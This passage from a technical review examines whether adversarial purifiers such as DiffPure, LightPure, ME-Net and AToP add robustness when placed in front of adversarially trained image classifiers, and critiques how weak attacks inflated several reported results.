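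By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the classifier already gets it wrong or if the attack fails. This makes no difference when testing the classifier itself, but if the images are then used to test a hybrid, many of the "attacked" images carry no attack. For example, Mao and colleagues' classifier has 89.69% clean accuracy in Singh and colleagues' tests and about 59% robust accuracy. Out of 100 images, AutoAttack therefore returns about 10 unchanged because the classifier already gets them wrong and about 59 unchanged because the attack fails. Only about 30 of the images that reach the purifier have been altered.

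Those 30 are also easy to repair. AutoAttack is designed only to change the classifier's prediction, not to make it confident in the wrong class, so many of its images may lie just across the decision boundary. A small change from the purifier can move them back to the correct side.

The test also hides the damage a purifier can do. The images most at risk are those that an attack has moved close to the boundary but the classifier still gets right, like the cat at 107 in the one-pixel example. By default, AutoAttack replaces these images with the clean originals.

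Croce and colleagues separated the two effects by also transferring a version of the attack that keeps the most damaging image it finds, even if that image doesn't fool the classifier. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Purifier | Classifier alone | Transferred attack, failures replaced with clean images | Transferred attack, failures kept | Attack aimed at the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
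| Hedge Defense | 63.0 | 69.2 | 65.9 | 61.0 |
| Mao and colleagues | 59.4 | 67.0 | 63.9 | 58.4 |

With the default settings, the purifiers appear to add 6 to 8 points. Keeping the failed attempts cuts the gain to between 3 and 5 points, and an attack that accounts for the purifier turns it into a small loss. For SODEF, changing the transferred attack was enough to turn the gain into a loss. A robust classifier smaller than the one in RobustBench's correction scored 53.9% alone. With SODEF, it scored 60.9% on transferred AutoAttack images and 52.2% on the version that kept failed attempts.

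All three original papers also attacked the full hybrid, but these attacks were not much use. Wu and colleagues' attack ignored the randomness of their purifier. Mao and colleagues' attack did no better than the transferred ones, and neither did Hwang and colleagues', which was designed to fool the classifier and the discriminator together. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well as one who knows less, so a result like this usually means the attack is poor.

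### Where a purifier did help

AID-purifier raised robust accuracy on SVHN, the house-number dataset, from 10.5% to 29.1% with perturbations limited to 12/255. Accuracy fell to 25.0% when Croce and colleagues ran a longer attack with 1,000 steps and ten restarts, so it might fall further under an even stronger attack. Under the transferred attack, accuracy had been 62.0%.

Even the 29.1% does not justify using the purifier, because the classifier's 10.5% is very low for a network that had supposedly been through adversarial training. Croce and colleagues report that ordinary adversarial training can give more than 40% robust accuracy and 86% clean accuracy on this task. Someone who wants a robust SVHN classifier would do better to retrain the weak classifier than to add AID-purifier to it.

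Across its three datasets, AID-purifier raised accuracy by 18.6 points where the classifier started at 10.5% and lowered it by about 5 points where the classifier started at 23.3% and 49.3%. This is consistent with a weak classifier leaving more misclassified images for the purifier to correct and fewer correctly classified ones for it to spoil. But the datasets and attack limits also differ, and three cases can't establish a trend.

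The largest gain in the study came from putting a purifier by Yoon and colleagues in front of a *standard* classifier, which raised robust accuracy from 0% to 33.7%. The purifier is closely related to diffusion purification. It adds Gaussian noise to the image and removes it in ten steps with a denoising network. It does this ten times and averages the classifier's predictions. Yoon and colleagues had reported 69.71%, using BPDA as their strongest attack. Croce and colleagues instead computed gradients through the denoising network and averaged 200 gradients at each attack step, which roughly halved the score. *TARO* later reported a similar 37.27% under PGD+EOT.

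The purifier most like DiffPure had a real effect, but that study did not test it in front of a robust classifier. It is therefore unclear whether the purifier would correct errors that a robust classifier would also make, or mostly errors that such a classifier would avoid anyway.

### How diffusion purifiers differ

There are reasons to think a diffusion purifier could work either better or worse with a robust classifier than those four purifiers did.

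The best argument for using a diffusion model as the purifier is that it is independent of the classifier. All four purifiers use the classifier's own loss, confidence or internal activations to guide their changes to an image, so they are likely to fail on the images it misclassifies. A diffusion model learns from images without reference to the classifier, so the two may well fail on different images, which would let the purifier correct more of the classifier's errors.

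Diffusion purifiers, however, move images much further than Hedge Defense does. Hedge Defense can change a pixel value by at most 8/255, about a tenth of DiffPure's change to the pixel it alters most. Much of the robust classifier's advantage comes from behaving well close to the clean image, and DiffPure may move the image out of that region.

Randomness also matters much more for diffusion purifiers. When Croce and colleagues fixed the random seed for Mao and colleagues' purifier, robust accuracy fell only from 58.4% to 56.4%. For diffusion purification, Yuezhang and Wei cite robust accuracy estimates of 46.84% under PGD+EOT and 16.8% when the randomness is controlled. A diffusion hybrid would probably keep much of the protection that randomness gives against a single attack attempt. But randomness also makes it hard to tell whether a hybrid scores higher because the classifier is robust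 or because the attack is weaker.

Overall, I would not read the results for the four purifiers as a forecast for DiffPure.

### Generative purifiers on robust classifiers

DiffPure's first evaluation included a robust classifier. Under ℓ2 attacks, DiffPure with a standard classifier did slightly worse than the best robust classifier trained with extra data, and using a robust classifier behind DiffPure closed this gap. But the evaluation used AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, which overstated DiffPure's own robustness to ℓ∞ attacks by at least 20 points, so the small gain from adding a robust classifier is weak evidence that the combination helps.

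Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, tested a purifier based on a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The purifier hides random patches of the image, and the generator fills them in. Placing this purifier in front of an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a fairly small network, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered clean accuracy. Lin and colleagues plot these changes but describe only their direction, not their size.

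This purifier had itself been adversarially trained, with the classifier frozen. The hybrid therefore had two adversarially trained parts, so the test doesn't measure what an ordinary purifier would add. The attack is also a concern, because Lin and colleagues combined BPDA with averaging over 20 runs in these experiments, and BPDA's approximation is rough for a network that generates the contents of missing patches.

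Khalili, Bright and colleagues (2024), in *LightPure*, came closer to a full comparison. LightPure is a purifier for phones, drones and other devices with little computing power. It keeps the noising half of a diffusion model but replaces the long denoising chain with a GAN that cleans the image in one pass. During training it noises each image in two steps, with a total noise variance about half that of DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

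The LightPure paper compares an adversarially trained classifier alone, LightPure with a standard classifier, and LightPure with the adversarially trained classifier. The combination was slightly more robust than either defence alone, but slightly less accurate on clean images. The paper concludes that the two defences are "orthogonal", meaning that a defender can simply combine them.

The attack does not support such a strong conclusion. Khalili and colleagues used only a grey-box attack for this comparison, in which the attacker knows part of the system. In one of their two descriptions, the attacker has the classifier's gradients but knows nothing about the purifier. In the other, the attacker knows the design of both parts but computes the attack on substitutes. Either way, the attack does not use gradients through the actual hybrid. Tests of Hedge Defense and of Mao and colleagues' purifier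 showed gains of 3 to 8 points under attacks with the same limitation, and those gains disappeared under better attacks. LightPure's slight gain could easily disappear too.

Khalili and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that an attacker with full access to a drone's internal computations could probably do something worse than alter a few pixels, so they consider grey-box attacks the most realistic for such devices. That is reasonable for a designer who only has to deal with grey-box attackers. But grey-box tests don't help determine whether the two kinds of robustness add up, because much of the protection comes from the attacker not knowing about the purifier. They did run white-box attacks on LightPure with a standard classifier, and found CIFAR-10 much harder to defend than a dataset of traffic signs.

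### Robust CLIP encoders

More recent work has moved from small classifiers to CLIP, a model that maps images and text to embeddings in a shared space. CLIP classifies an image by finding the class description whose embedding is closest to the image's. Methods such as TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE make CLIP more robust by fine-tuning its image encoder on attacked images.

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) adds a test-time defence that it calls a counterattack. It reports that attacked images are "falsely stable", meaning that a little random noise changes their embeddings less than it changes those of clean images. If an image looks too stable, the defender takes two gradient steps that push its embedding away from its original position, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. This purifier belongs to the same family as Hedge Defense and uses no diffusion model.

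The table gives average accuracy in percent over 16 datasets. The attack is PGD with ten steps and an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255.

| Image encoder | Robust, alone | Robust, with counterattack | Clean, alone | Clean, with counterattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 2.70 | 39.17 | 61.51 | 59.75 |
| TeCoA | 26.54 | 29.06 | 40.25 | 39.81 |
| PMG-AFT | 28.76 | 30.81 | 42.30 | 41.89 |
| FARE | 20.00 | 33.85 | 51.02 | 49.92 |

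The counterattack adds 36 points to the original encoder but only 2 or 3 to TeCoA and PMG-AFT. FARE, which starts out the least robust of the three, gains almost 14. Every hybrid scores below the original encoder with the counterattack, on both clean and attacked images. Taken at face value, these results mean that adversarial training makes this purifier work worse.

According to the paper, this happens because adversarial fine-tuning makes the encoder less sensitive to pixel changes. That is the purpose of adversarial training, but the counterattack relies on that sensitivity to find a useful direction. The paper suggests that FARE preserves more of the encoder's original sensitivity because it fine-tunes without class labels. The loss of sensitivity should affect any purifier that uses the classifier's gradients, but not DiffPure, which doesn't use the classifier.

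The distance argument also applies here. The fine-tuned encoders learned to tolerate changes of 1/255, but an attack of 1/255 and a counterattack of 4/255 can together move a pixel value by 5/255. The fine-tuned encoders still gained a little on average, so any harm from exceeding the training range evidently did not outweigh the benefit of the counterattack.

All these scores assume an attacker who knows the encoder's weights but does not know that the defender will run a counterattack. They are therefore comparable to the scores under transferred attacks on Hedge Defense, and the original encoder's 39.17% could fall a long way under a stronger attack. Most of the fine-tuned encoders' robustness does not depend on the counterattack, so their scores should fall less, and the order in the table might well reverse.

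CLIPure, another purifier that optimises at test time with CLIP, shows how large the correction can be. The reported robust accuracies of its two versions on CIFAR-10 were 91.1% and 88.0%. According to *TARO*, the attack had treated the purifier's internal gradient steps as constants, so it did not account for how a change to the image would alter the purification. When the attack included those gradients, both versions' robust accuracy fell to 0.0%.

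### The missing comparison

*TARO* (2026) compares several diffusion purifiers with robust classifiers but doesn't combine them. It puts the purifiers only in front of classifiers trained on clean images, which is a sensible way to study a purifier because any robustness must come from purification. With WideResNet-70-16 and the usual ℓ∞ limit, it lists accuracy under attack as 0.0% for the standard classifier, 57.03% for the same classifier with DiffPure and 72.46% for a robust classifier alone.

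The table shows which of the four systems each set of tests covers. The last column shows whether the attack accounted for the purifier.

| Tests | Standard | Standard + purifier | Robust | Robust + purifier | Attack includes purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues, four purifiers | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Croce and colleagues, Yoon and colleagues' purifier | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
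| Khalili and colleagues, LightPure | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| *TARO*, diffusion purifiers | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Two sets of tests cover all four systems, but their attacks bypass the purifier. The tests with better attacks each leave out at least one system. For DiffPure, the missing result is its robust accuracy in front of a robust classifier when PGD+EOT computes gradients through both the purifier and the classifier.

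The amount of computation required doesn't explain the gap. Lee and Kim's recommended attack needs a lot of it, about 2 million gradient computations for the usual 512 test images, but attacking a purifier with a robust classifier behind it takes about as much as attacking one with a standard classifier of the same architecture. Researchers have already done this much computation for standard classifiers, and robust classifiers with the same architectures are free to download.

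The newest purifiers make the missing test more interesting because their scores with standard classifiers are now close to or above those of robust classifiers. With WideResNet-28-10, *TARO*'s purifier kept 88.27% accuracy under PGD+EOT with approximate gradients, and 71.09% under AutoAttack with gradients through the whole purification. A version with an added model of typical attack patterns kept 87.50% under the same AutoAttack. The two AutoAttack figures come from only 128 images, so their standard errors are about 4 and 3 points. If the 87.50% figure holds up under attacks by other groups, a robust classifier would have few errors left to correct, and its lower clean accuracy might outweigh that benefit.

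## Training the classifier on purified images

A purifier alters every image, attacked or not, and an off-the-shelf classifier hasn't been trained on purified images, so training it on them should help. So far the evidence favours doing this without attacks, since fine-tuning on purified clean images raised provable accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 8 points. Adding attacks to the training has worked less well. The best-documented attempt, which used a simpler purifier than a diffusion model, was less robust than adversarial training alone.

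### Two training procedures

Training on purified *clean* images adapts the classifier to the purifier's distortions. The purifier g keeps its weights, and the trainer looks for classifier weights θ that solve:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\, L(\theta,\, g_{\omega}(x_i),\, y_i)$$

Here ω stands for the purifier's random draws and 𝔼 for the average over them. In one training step with DiffPure, the trainer takes a picture of a cat, adds noise, removes it and gives the classifier the slightly changed picture. The loss compares the prediction with the label "cat", and the trainer uses its gradient to update θ. No gradient has to pass through the purifier, so the trainer can purify the training set in advance. This is not adversarial training, because no attacker perturbs the images.

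Training on purified *attacked* images is adversarial training with the purifier in the loop:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\, L(\theta,\, g_{\omega}(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i)$$

The maximum is outside the average over the purifier's noise because the attacker must choose δ before that noise is drawn. Each training step begins with an attack on the whole system. The trainer changes the cat image slightly, purifies and classifies it, and backpropagates through both networks to the pixels. After perhaps seven rounds, the trainer purifies the attacked image once more and updates θ on the result. Every round requires backpropagating through the purifier, even though its weights stay fixed.

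Running this attack through a diffusion purifier for every training image already takes a lot of compute, and averaging over 20 noise draws would multiply that by 20. This is a serious obstacle in practice. Lin and colleagues needed 144 minutes to generate 1,000 images and fine-tune a diffusion model on them. Faster options include BPDA, a single noise draw per round, or an attack on the classifier alone. All of them weaken the training attack, and adversarial training can fail when that attack is weak.

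### Fine-tuning on purified clean images

The mismatch between purifier and classifier can be large. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, Chen and Lu (2025) found that adding DiffPure to an unchanged WideResNet-28-10 reduced its clean accuracy from 94.78% to about 88% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.66% to about 62% on CIFAR-100.

Chen and Lu's explanation is that classifiers train on rotated, recoloured and blended images but diffusion models mostly don't, so the purifier pulls unusual images towards its own training set. One of their results fits this poorly. When they purified CIFAR-100 images with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 81.00%, but if their explanation were right, a purifier trained on a different dataset should do more harm.

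The classifier in these experiments was not retrained on purified images, so the results don't show how much of the lost accuracy retraining could recover. Retraining could not recover all of it, because if the purifier turns a leopard into a convincing tiger, no classifier can tell what the original was.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) did retrain the classifier. Their defence adds Gaussian noise to an image, removes it with a single pass through a diffusion model and classifies the result. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. They first used unchanged classifiers, then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 training images noised and denoised in the same way. The table gives accuracy in percent. The figures under the ℓ2 limits are certified, meaning they are backed by a proof.

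| Classifier | Fine-tuned | Clean | ℓ2 0.25 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 0.75 | ℓ2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | no | 83.8 | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | yes | 85.9 | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Vision transformer | no | 88.1 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Vision transformer | yes | 91.2 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

(The ℓ2 1.0 column uses more noise than the others, so clean accuracy there is lower than the table shows, for instance 74.5% for the fine-tuned WideResNet.)

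Fine-tuning helped in every case. The WideResNet gained 8.1 points at a limit of 0.5 and 10.3 at a limit of 1.0. The vision transformer, which had been pretrained on a much larger set of images, gained only 2 to 3 points. Carlini and colleagues found that it performed better on denoised images from the start, so fine-tuning had less to correct.

A better denoiser can also reduce the mismatch. With a deterministic sampler that calls the diffusion model 35 times instead of once, the unchanged WideResNet's accuracy at the middle noise level rose from 64.0% to 73.0%. Some of the benefit of fine-tuning may therefore be available without retraining the classifier, though this takes more computation per image.

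None of this involves adversarial training, but the same paper lists results for SmoothAdv, which adversarially trains a classifier on noisy images without a denoiser. Without extra data, SmoothAdv certifies 57.6% at a limit of 0.5 and 38.3% at 1.0. The fine-tuned WideResNet is about 6 points better at 0.5 and 2 points worse at 1.0. One could combine the two methods by adversarially training the classifier on denoised images, but Carlini and colleagues did not test this.

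### What the certificate guarantees

The certificate comes from randomised smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the correct class wins a share p of the runs, with p above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change shorter than R can then alter the majority answer, where:

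$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, a guarantee up to an ℓ2 length of 0.5 requires Φ⁻¹(p) = 2, so the correct class must get about 97.7% of the votes. An attack of length 0.5 can lower Φ⁻¹(p) by at most 0.5/0.25 = 2, which leaves the correct class with at least half the votes. Fine-tuning matters so much here because it can make an image certifiable at 0.5 without changing the majority answer, for example by raising the share of correct votes from 95% to 98%.

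Carlini and colleagues estimated p from 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image, which leaves only a small chance of statistical error. They did not need to run an attack. Unlike a score under PGD+EOT, certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against any attack within the stated ℓ2 limit, including future ones.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to a single purification run like DiffPure's. It also covers only small changes. On CIFAR-10, a certificate for changes of ℓ2 length up to 0.5 covers all ℓ∞ attacks only up to about 2.3/255. The 63.8% is therefore not comparable with DiffPure's scores at 8/255.

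### ME-Net: adversarial training behind a purifier

*ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tried both training procedures with a purifier that contains no neural network. The purifier deletes pixels at random and estimates the full image from the rest. The estimate relies on images being close to low rank, meaning that a few patterns of rows and columns account for most of the picture. Deleting pixels should break up the attack, and the reconstruction should preserve the broad shapes.

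Ordinary training used ten reconstructions of every training image, each made from a different random mask. Adversarial training used seven steps of PGD against the purifier and classifier together, with a new mask at each step and BPDA to approximate the purifier's gradient.

Their CIFAR-10 results at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 cover all four systems needed for a fair comparison. A standard ResNet-18 had 0.0% robust accuracy. It reached 40.8% with the purifier and ordinary training, 45.0% with adversarial training alone, and 52.8% with the purifier and adversarial training combined. The combination also had higher clean accuracy than adversarial training alone (84.0% vs. 79.4%). On SVHN, the combination raised robust accuracy from 47.1% to 69.4%.

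Even taken at face value, the CIFAR-10 gains from purification and adversarial training overlap considerably. If the purifier had corrected 40.8% of the adversarially trained network's errors, the hybrid would have reached about 67% accuracy.

The attack also appeared too weak. Yang and colleagues designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net, but the adversarially trained version kept more accuracy under them (62.5% and 74.7%) than under plain BPDA. None of their attacks averaged gradients over several masks, even though the purifier draws a new mask each time.

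*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports a retest that did average them over 40 masks per step. The retest used a faster reconstruction method, which discards the weaker patterns in the masked image. The adversarially trained version with this method scored 51.9% in the original paper, within a point of the main version. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for the retested models.

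| Attack | ME-Net, ordinary training | ME-Net, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA, one mask per step | 35 | 50 |
| BPDA, average over 40 masks per step | 15 | 32 |

The same ResNet-18 keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding the purifier made it less robust. According to the retest, this happened because the attack used in training was probably too weak to find the worst changes. Averaging over 40 masks during training might have helped, but it would have taken 280 gradient computations per image instead of seven.

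The model behind the original 52.8% was not retested this way, because adversarially training it takes on the order of 10 CPU-years. But an ordinarily trained model with the same reconstruction method fell to 13%, so the 52.8% would probably have fallen a long way too.

The amount of masking may also have inflated the original results. The adversarially trained version scored 47.4% when the masks kept 80% to 100% of the pixels and 52.8% when they kept 40% to 60%. Heavier masking may remove more of the adversarial perturbation, but it also adds randomness, which the original attack handled badly.

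The retest found one benefit of ordinary training on purified clean images, which was that it made the classifier itself slightly robust. When the testers removed the purifier and attacked this classifier directly, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, whereas a standard classifier's accuracy falls to about zero.

A diffusion purifier would probably make the training problem worse. BPDA is poorly suited to it, and exact gradients take far more compute than ME-Net's approximate ones. Someone who adversarially trained a classifier behind DiffPure with one noise draw per step could easily repeat ME-Net's result.

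### Training the classifier and purifier together

Ryu and Choi (2022) trained both parts, a design that Lin and colleagues criticise as slow. Their purifier is a small denoising network, not a diffusion model. In each round of training, PGD first produces an attacked image x′ that fools the classifier f. The purifier g then learns to turn x′ into something close to the clean image x that f also classifies correctly. Finally, the classifier trains on four versions of the image, with a loss of this form:

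$$L(f(x)) + \beta_1 L(f(g(x))) + \beta_2 L(f(x')) + \beta_3 L(f(g(x')))$$

The weights β set the importance of the purified clean image, the attacked image and the purified attacked image. The loss combines ordinary adversarial training with training on both kinds of purified image. But the attack that produces x′ targets the classifier, not the purifier and classifier together, so it doesn't search for changes that survive purification.

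On CIFAR-10, one version of the method had 89.20% clean accuracy and 94.78% accuracy under PGD. The PGD figure can't be a fair measure of robustness, since an attacker would do more damage by leaving the images unchanged. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, with 62.58% accuracy on clean images and 72.99% under PGD. PGD uses the correct label to compute its changes to an image, so a likely explanation is that the trained system had learned to infer the label from those changes.

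Chen and Lu report a similar pattern for their own purifier, which is trained on attacked images. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 73.67% for clean images and 76.22% for attacked ones, with attacks designed without taking the purifier into account.

A second version of Ryu and Choi's method uses TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.58% on clean images and 71.69% under a 20-step PGD attack. These numbers are at least possible, but 20-step PGD is a weak test for a method whose other version had results that failed this basic check.

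### What the defender gives up

An unmodified diffusion purifier can protect a classifier that its owner can't or doesn't want to retrain. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, Ankile, Midgley and Weisshaar (2023) put one in front of a ready-made network that detects cancer in tissue scans. At an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, accuracy under attack rose from 6% to 75%. Adversarial training failed on six of the seven architectures they tried, which ended up guessing at random, and the seventh reached 57%. The 75% may be too high, because they don't make clear whether the attack followed gradients through the diffusion model.

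Ankile and colleagues suggest training the diffusion model and classifier together, but note that the defence would then no longer work with arbitrary classifiers. Fine-tuning only the classifier leaves the purifier unchanged, so it can still protect other networks, and Carlini and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible next to the original training. However, the defender needs access to the classifier's weights and may have to repeat the fine-tuning after changing the purifier or the noise level.

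Training on attacks also introduces adversarial training's weakness against unseen attacks. The table shows the robust accuracy, in percent, that Lin and colleagues cite for ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 without a purifier. The StAdv attack shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

| Attack used in training | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 1 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
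| ℓ2 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| StAdv | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| All three | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 |

Each classifier does best against the attack it was trained on, and the classifier trained on all three attacks scores lower against each one than the classifier trained on that attack alone. A purifier might reduce this effect by weakening unseen attacks before they reach the classifier. ME-Net's results don't show whether it does, because Yang and colleagues focused mainly on ℓ∞ attacks. Fine-tuning on purified clean images should carry much less of this risk because it doesn't train the classifier on any attack.

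## Adversarially training the purifier with the classifier frozen: AToP

Adversarial training on purification (AToP) does the opposite of ME-Net by freezing the classifier and training the purifier on attacked images. Lin and colleagues applied it to two existing purifiers, a GAN and an autoencoder, and raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack by 13 to 14 points. Under PGD+EOT, usually the better test here, their preferred version gained less than 6 points, about as much as it gained on clean images. They did not use a diffusion model because the same training took about 140 times as long with one.

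### How AToP trains the purifier

An image passes through three stages. A random transform t damages it, the purifier g reconstructs it, and the classifier f labels the reconstruction. Lin and colleagues tried three transforms:

- Masking hides a quarter of the image in small square patches. On CIFAR-10 the patches are 4 × 4 pixels, so about 16 of the 64 patches disappear.
- Noise and masking adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the whole image, then hides a quarter of it.
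- Repeated masking makes four copies of the noisy image and hides a different quarter of each. It keeps only the pixels that the purifier fills in, so the purifier regenerates the entire image.

Both purifiers had already been trained to restore damaged images. The GAN, by Ughini and colleagues, fills in missing regions, and the autoencoder, by Wu and colleagues, reconstructs images from noisy, partly hidden copies. Neither had been trained to preserve the information needed for classification. If the mask hides a cat's ear, a generator may fill the gap with a convincing dog's ear, and its original training barely penalises this.

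AToP adds such a penalty. In one training step, the trainer attacks a picture of a cat, damages it with the random transform, and passes the purifier's reconstruction to the classifier. The gradient of the loss then flows back through the classifier, whose weights stay fixed, and updates the purifier. The loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{org}}(x',\theta_g) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(x',y,\theta_g,\theta_f)$$

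Here x′ is the attacked image, y is its correct label, and θ_g and θ_f are the weights of the purifier and classifier. L_org is the loss that the purifier was originally trained with. L_cls is the classifier's loss on the reconstruction, and Lin and colleagues set its weight λ to 0.1. For the GAN, the original loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{org}} = \mathbb{E}[D(x')] - \mathbb{E}[D(g(t(x')))] + \mathbb{E}\,\|x'-g(t(x'))\|_1$$

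D is the discriminator, which gives more realistic images higher scores. The purifier can lower the loss by making reconstructions that score higher, which discourages blurred or unnatural output. The last term measures the pixel difference between the reconstruction and the input, which discourages realistic images that don't match the input. L_cls penalizes the purifier for leaving enough of the attack in place to fool the classifier, or for removing the attack but producing a clean-looking image of the wrong class.

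The pixel term compares the reconstruction with the *attacked* image, not the clean one, so on its own it would train the purifier to restore the attack. Lin and colleagues accept this as long as the classifier still labels the image correctly. The protection therefore has to come from the random transform and the classification loss.

If g and f are treated as a single deep network, AToP is ordinary adversarial training of that network with its last layers frozen. The purifier only has to produce an image that f labels correctly, even if it doesn't recover the clean image. Lin and colleagues noticed that their trained purifiers add information to images that helps classification. This could make a purifier depend on the classifier it was trained with, and they don't report whether a purifier trained with one classifier also protects another.

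### Results under AutoAttack

The table gives robust accuracy in percent with a standard WideResNet-28-10, before and after AToP.

| Test | Autoencoder | Autoencoder + AToP | GAN | GAN + AToP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.73 | 59.18 | 59.57 | 72.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 45.12 | 65.43 | 63.69 | 80.47 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38.48 | 40.23 | 38.89 | 43.55 |

Lin and colleagues tested on the usual 512 images. The CIFAR-10 gains are much too large to be sampling noise, but the autoencoder's 1.75-point gain on CIFAR-100 could be.

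With the larger WideResNet-70-16, the GAN reached 76.37% robust accuracy and 91.99% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is nominally better than the 73.71% of the best robust classifier on RobustBench, even though the classifier behind the GAN was never trained on adversarial examples. But DiffPure also scored above 70% before better attacks reduced its score to about 46%. Comparing the purifier before and after AToP is more informative than the absolute score because both versions were tested against the same kind of attack. The comparison could still mislead if the training made the purifier harder to attack with AutoAttack without making it much more robust.

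The results on unseen attacks are encouraging. With a ResNet-50 classifier, AToP kept 71.2% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 73.4% under ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 1, and 56.4% under StAdv. The ResNet-50 adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks had kept only 4.8% under StAdv. Training the purifier on one kind of attack evidently did not make the system as brittle as that classifier, probably because noise and masking disrupt any small perturbation.

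DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% in the same comparison, so AToP's lead over it is within sampling error. The comparison also omits the GAN before AToP training, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training raised or lowered the purifier's robustness to unseen attacks.

### Training on one-step attacks

Lin and colleagues trained the purifier on attacks from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes one gradient and moves every pixel value by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss. FGSM needs the least computation of any gradient attack, but Mądry and colleagues had found that a network trained on one-step attacks can overfit to them. Tang and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Overfitting Does Matter*, rely on this overfitting for their defence, which uses FGSM itself to purify images at test time.

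AToP's ablation experiments used a ResNet-18 and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The attacks averaged over 20 runs but used BPDA with an identity gradient for the transform and purifier. CW is a gradient attack designed to push a wrong class's score above the correct one's. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Transform | AToP | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
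| Masking | no | 93.36 | 16.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 21.09 |
| Masking | yes | 93.36 | 91.99 | 36.72 | 39.45 | 87.89 |
| Noise and masking | no | 84.18 | 55.08 | 70.90 | 67.97 | 87.70 |
| Noise and masking | yes | 90.04 | 89.84 | 84.57 | 84.38 | 88.87 |
| Repeated masking | no | 75.98 | 67.97 | 70.70 | 70.31 | 75.20 |
| Repeated masking | yes | 80.02 | 70.90 | 72.07 | 73.44 | 76.56 |

With masking alone, the trained purifier appears to overfit to FGSM. FGSM lowers its accuracy by just over one point, while 20 steps of PGD lower it by almost 57. Adding noise seems to remove most of this gap but may only hide it, because the noise also weakens the attack.

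Some of the other numbers can't be good estimates of robustness. Before AToP, the purifier with noise and masking kept 55.08% accuracy under one step of FGSM and 67.97% under 1,000 steps of PGD. A 1,000-step attack should lower accuracy at least as much as a one-step attack under the same limit. Under CW, the same purifier scored 87.70%, higher than its accuracy with no attack. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the trained purifier with noise and masking again scored lower under FGSM (75.20%) than under 1,000 steps of PGD (82.03%).

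The identity gradient is the likely cause. If the mask hides a pixel, changing that pixel has no effect on the output, and the patch that replaces it depends on its neighbours. The identity approximation ignores both facts, so extra PGD steps mostly refine the attack against the approximation rather than the real system. The scores are therefore probably far above the true robust accuracy.

### A smaller gain under PGD+EOT

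Lin and colleagues also ran PGD+EOT with an ℓ2 limit of 1 and the same ResNet-18. They followed Lee and Kim's guidance, which implies that the attack used gradients through both the purifier and the classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after AToP.

| Transform | Clean | PGD+EOT, 10 steps | PGD+EOT, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 93.36 → 93.36 | 20.31 → 27.34 | 15.04 → 22.46 |
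| Noise and masking | 84.18 → 90.04 | 67.19 → 69.92 | 63.09 → 68.75 |
| Repeated masking | 75.98 → 80.02 | 28.52 → 46.48 | 26.17 → 41.60 |

The headline AutoAttack results use the noise-and-masking transform. With this transform, AToP raised robust accuracy at 20 steps by 5.66 points and clean accuracy by 5.86 points. Robust accuracy was 75% of clean accuracy before training and 76% after, so the attack defeated almost the same share of the images that the system could classify. The gain may therefore come mainly from better reconstructions rather than more resistance to attack.

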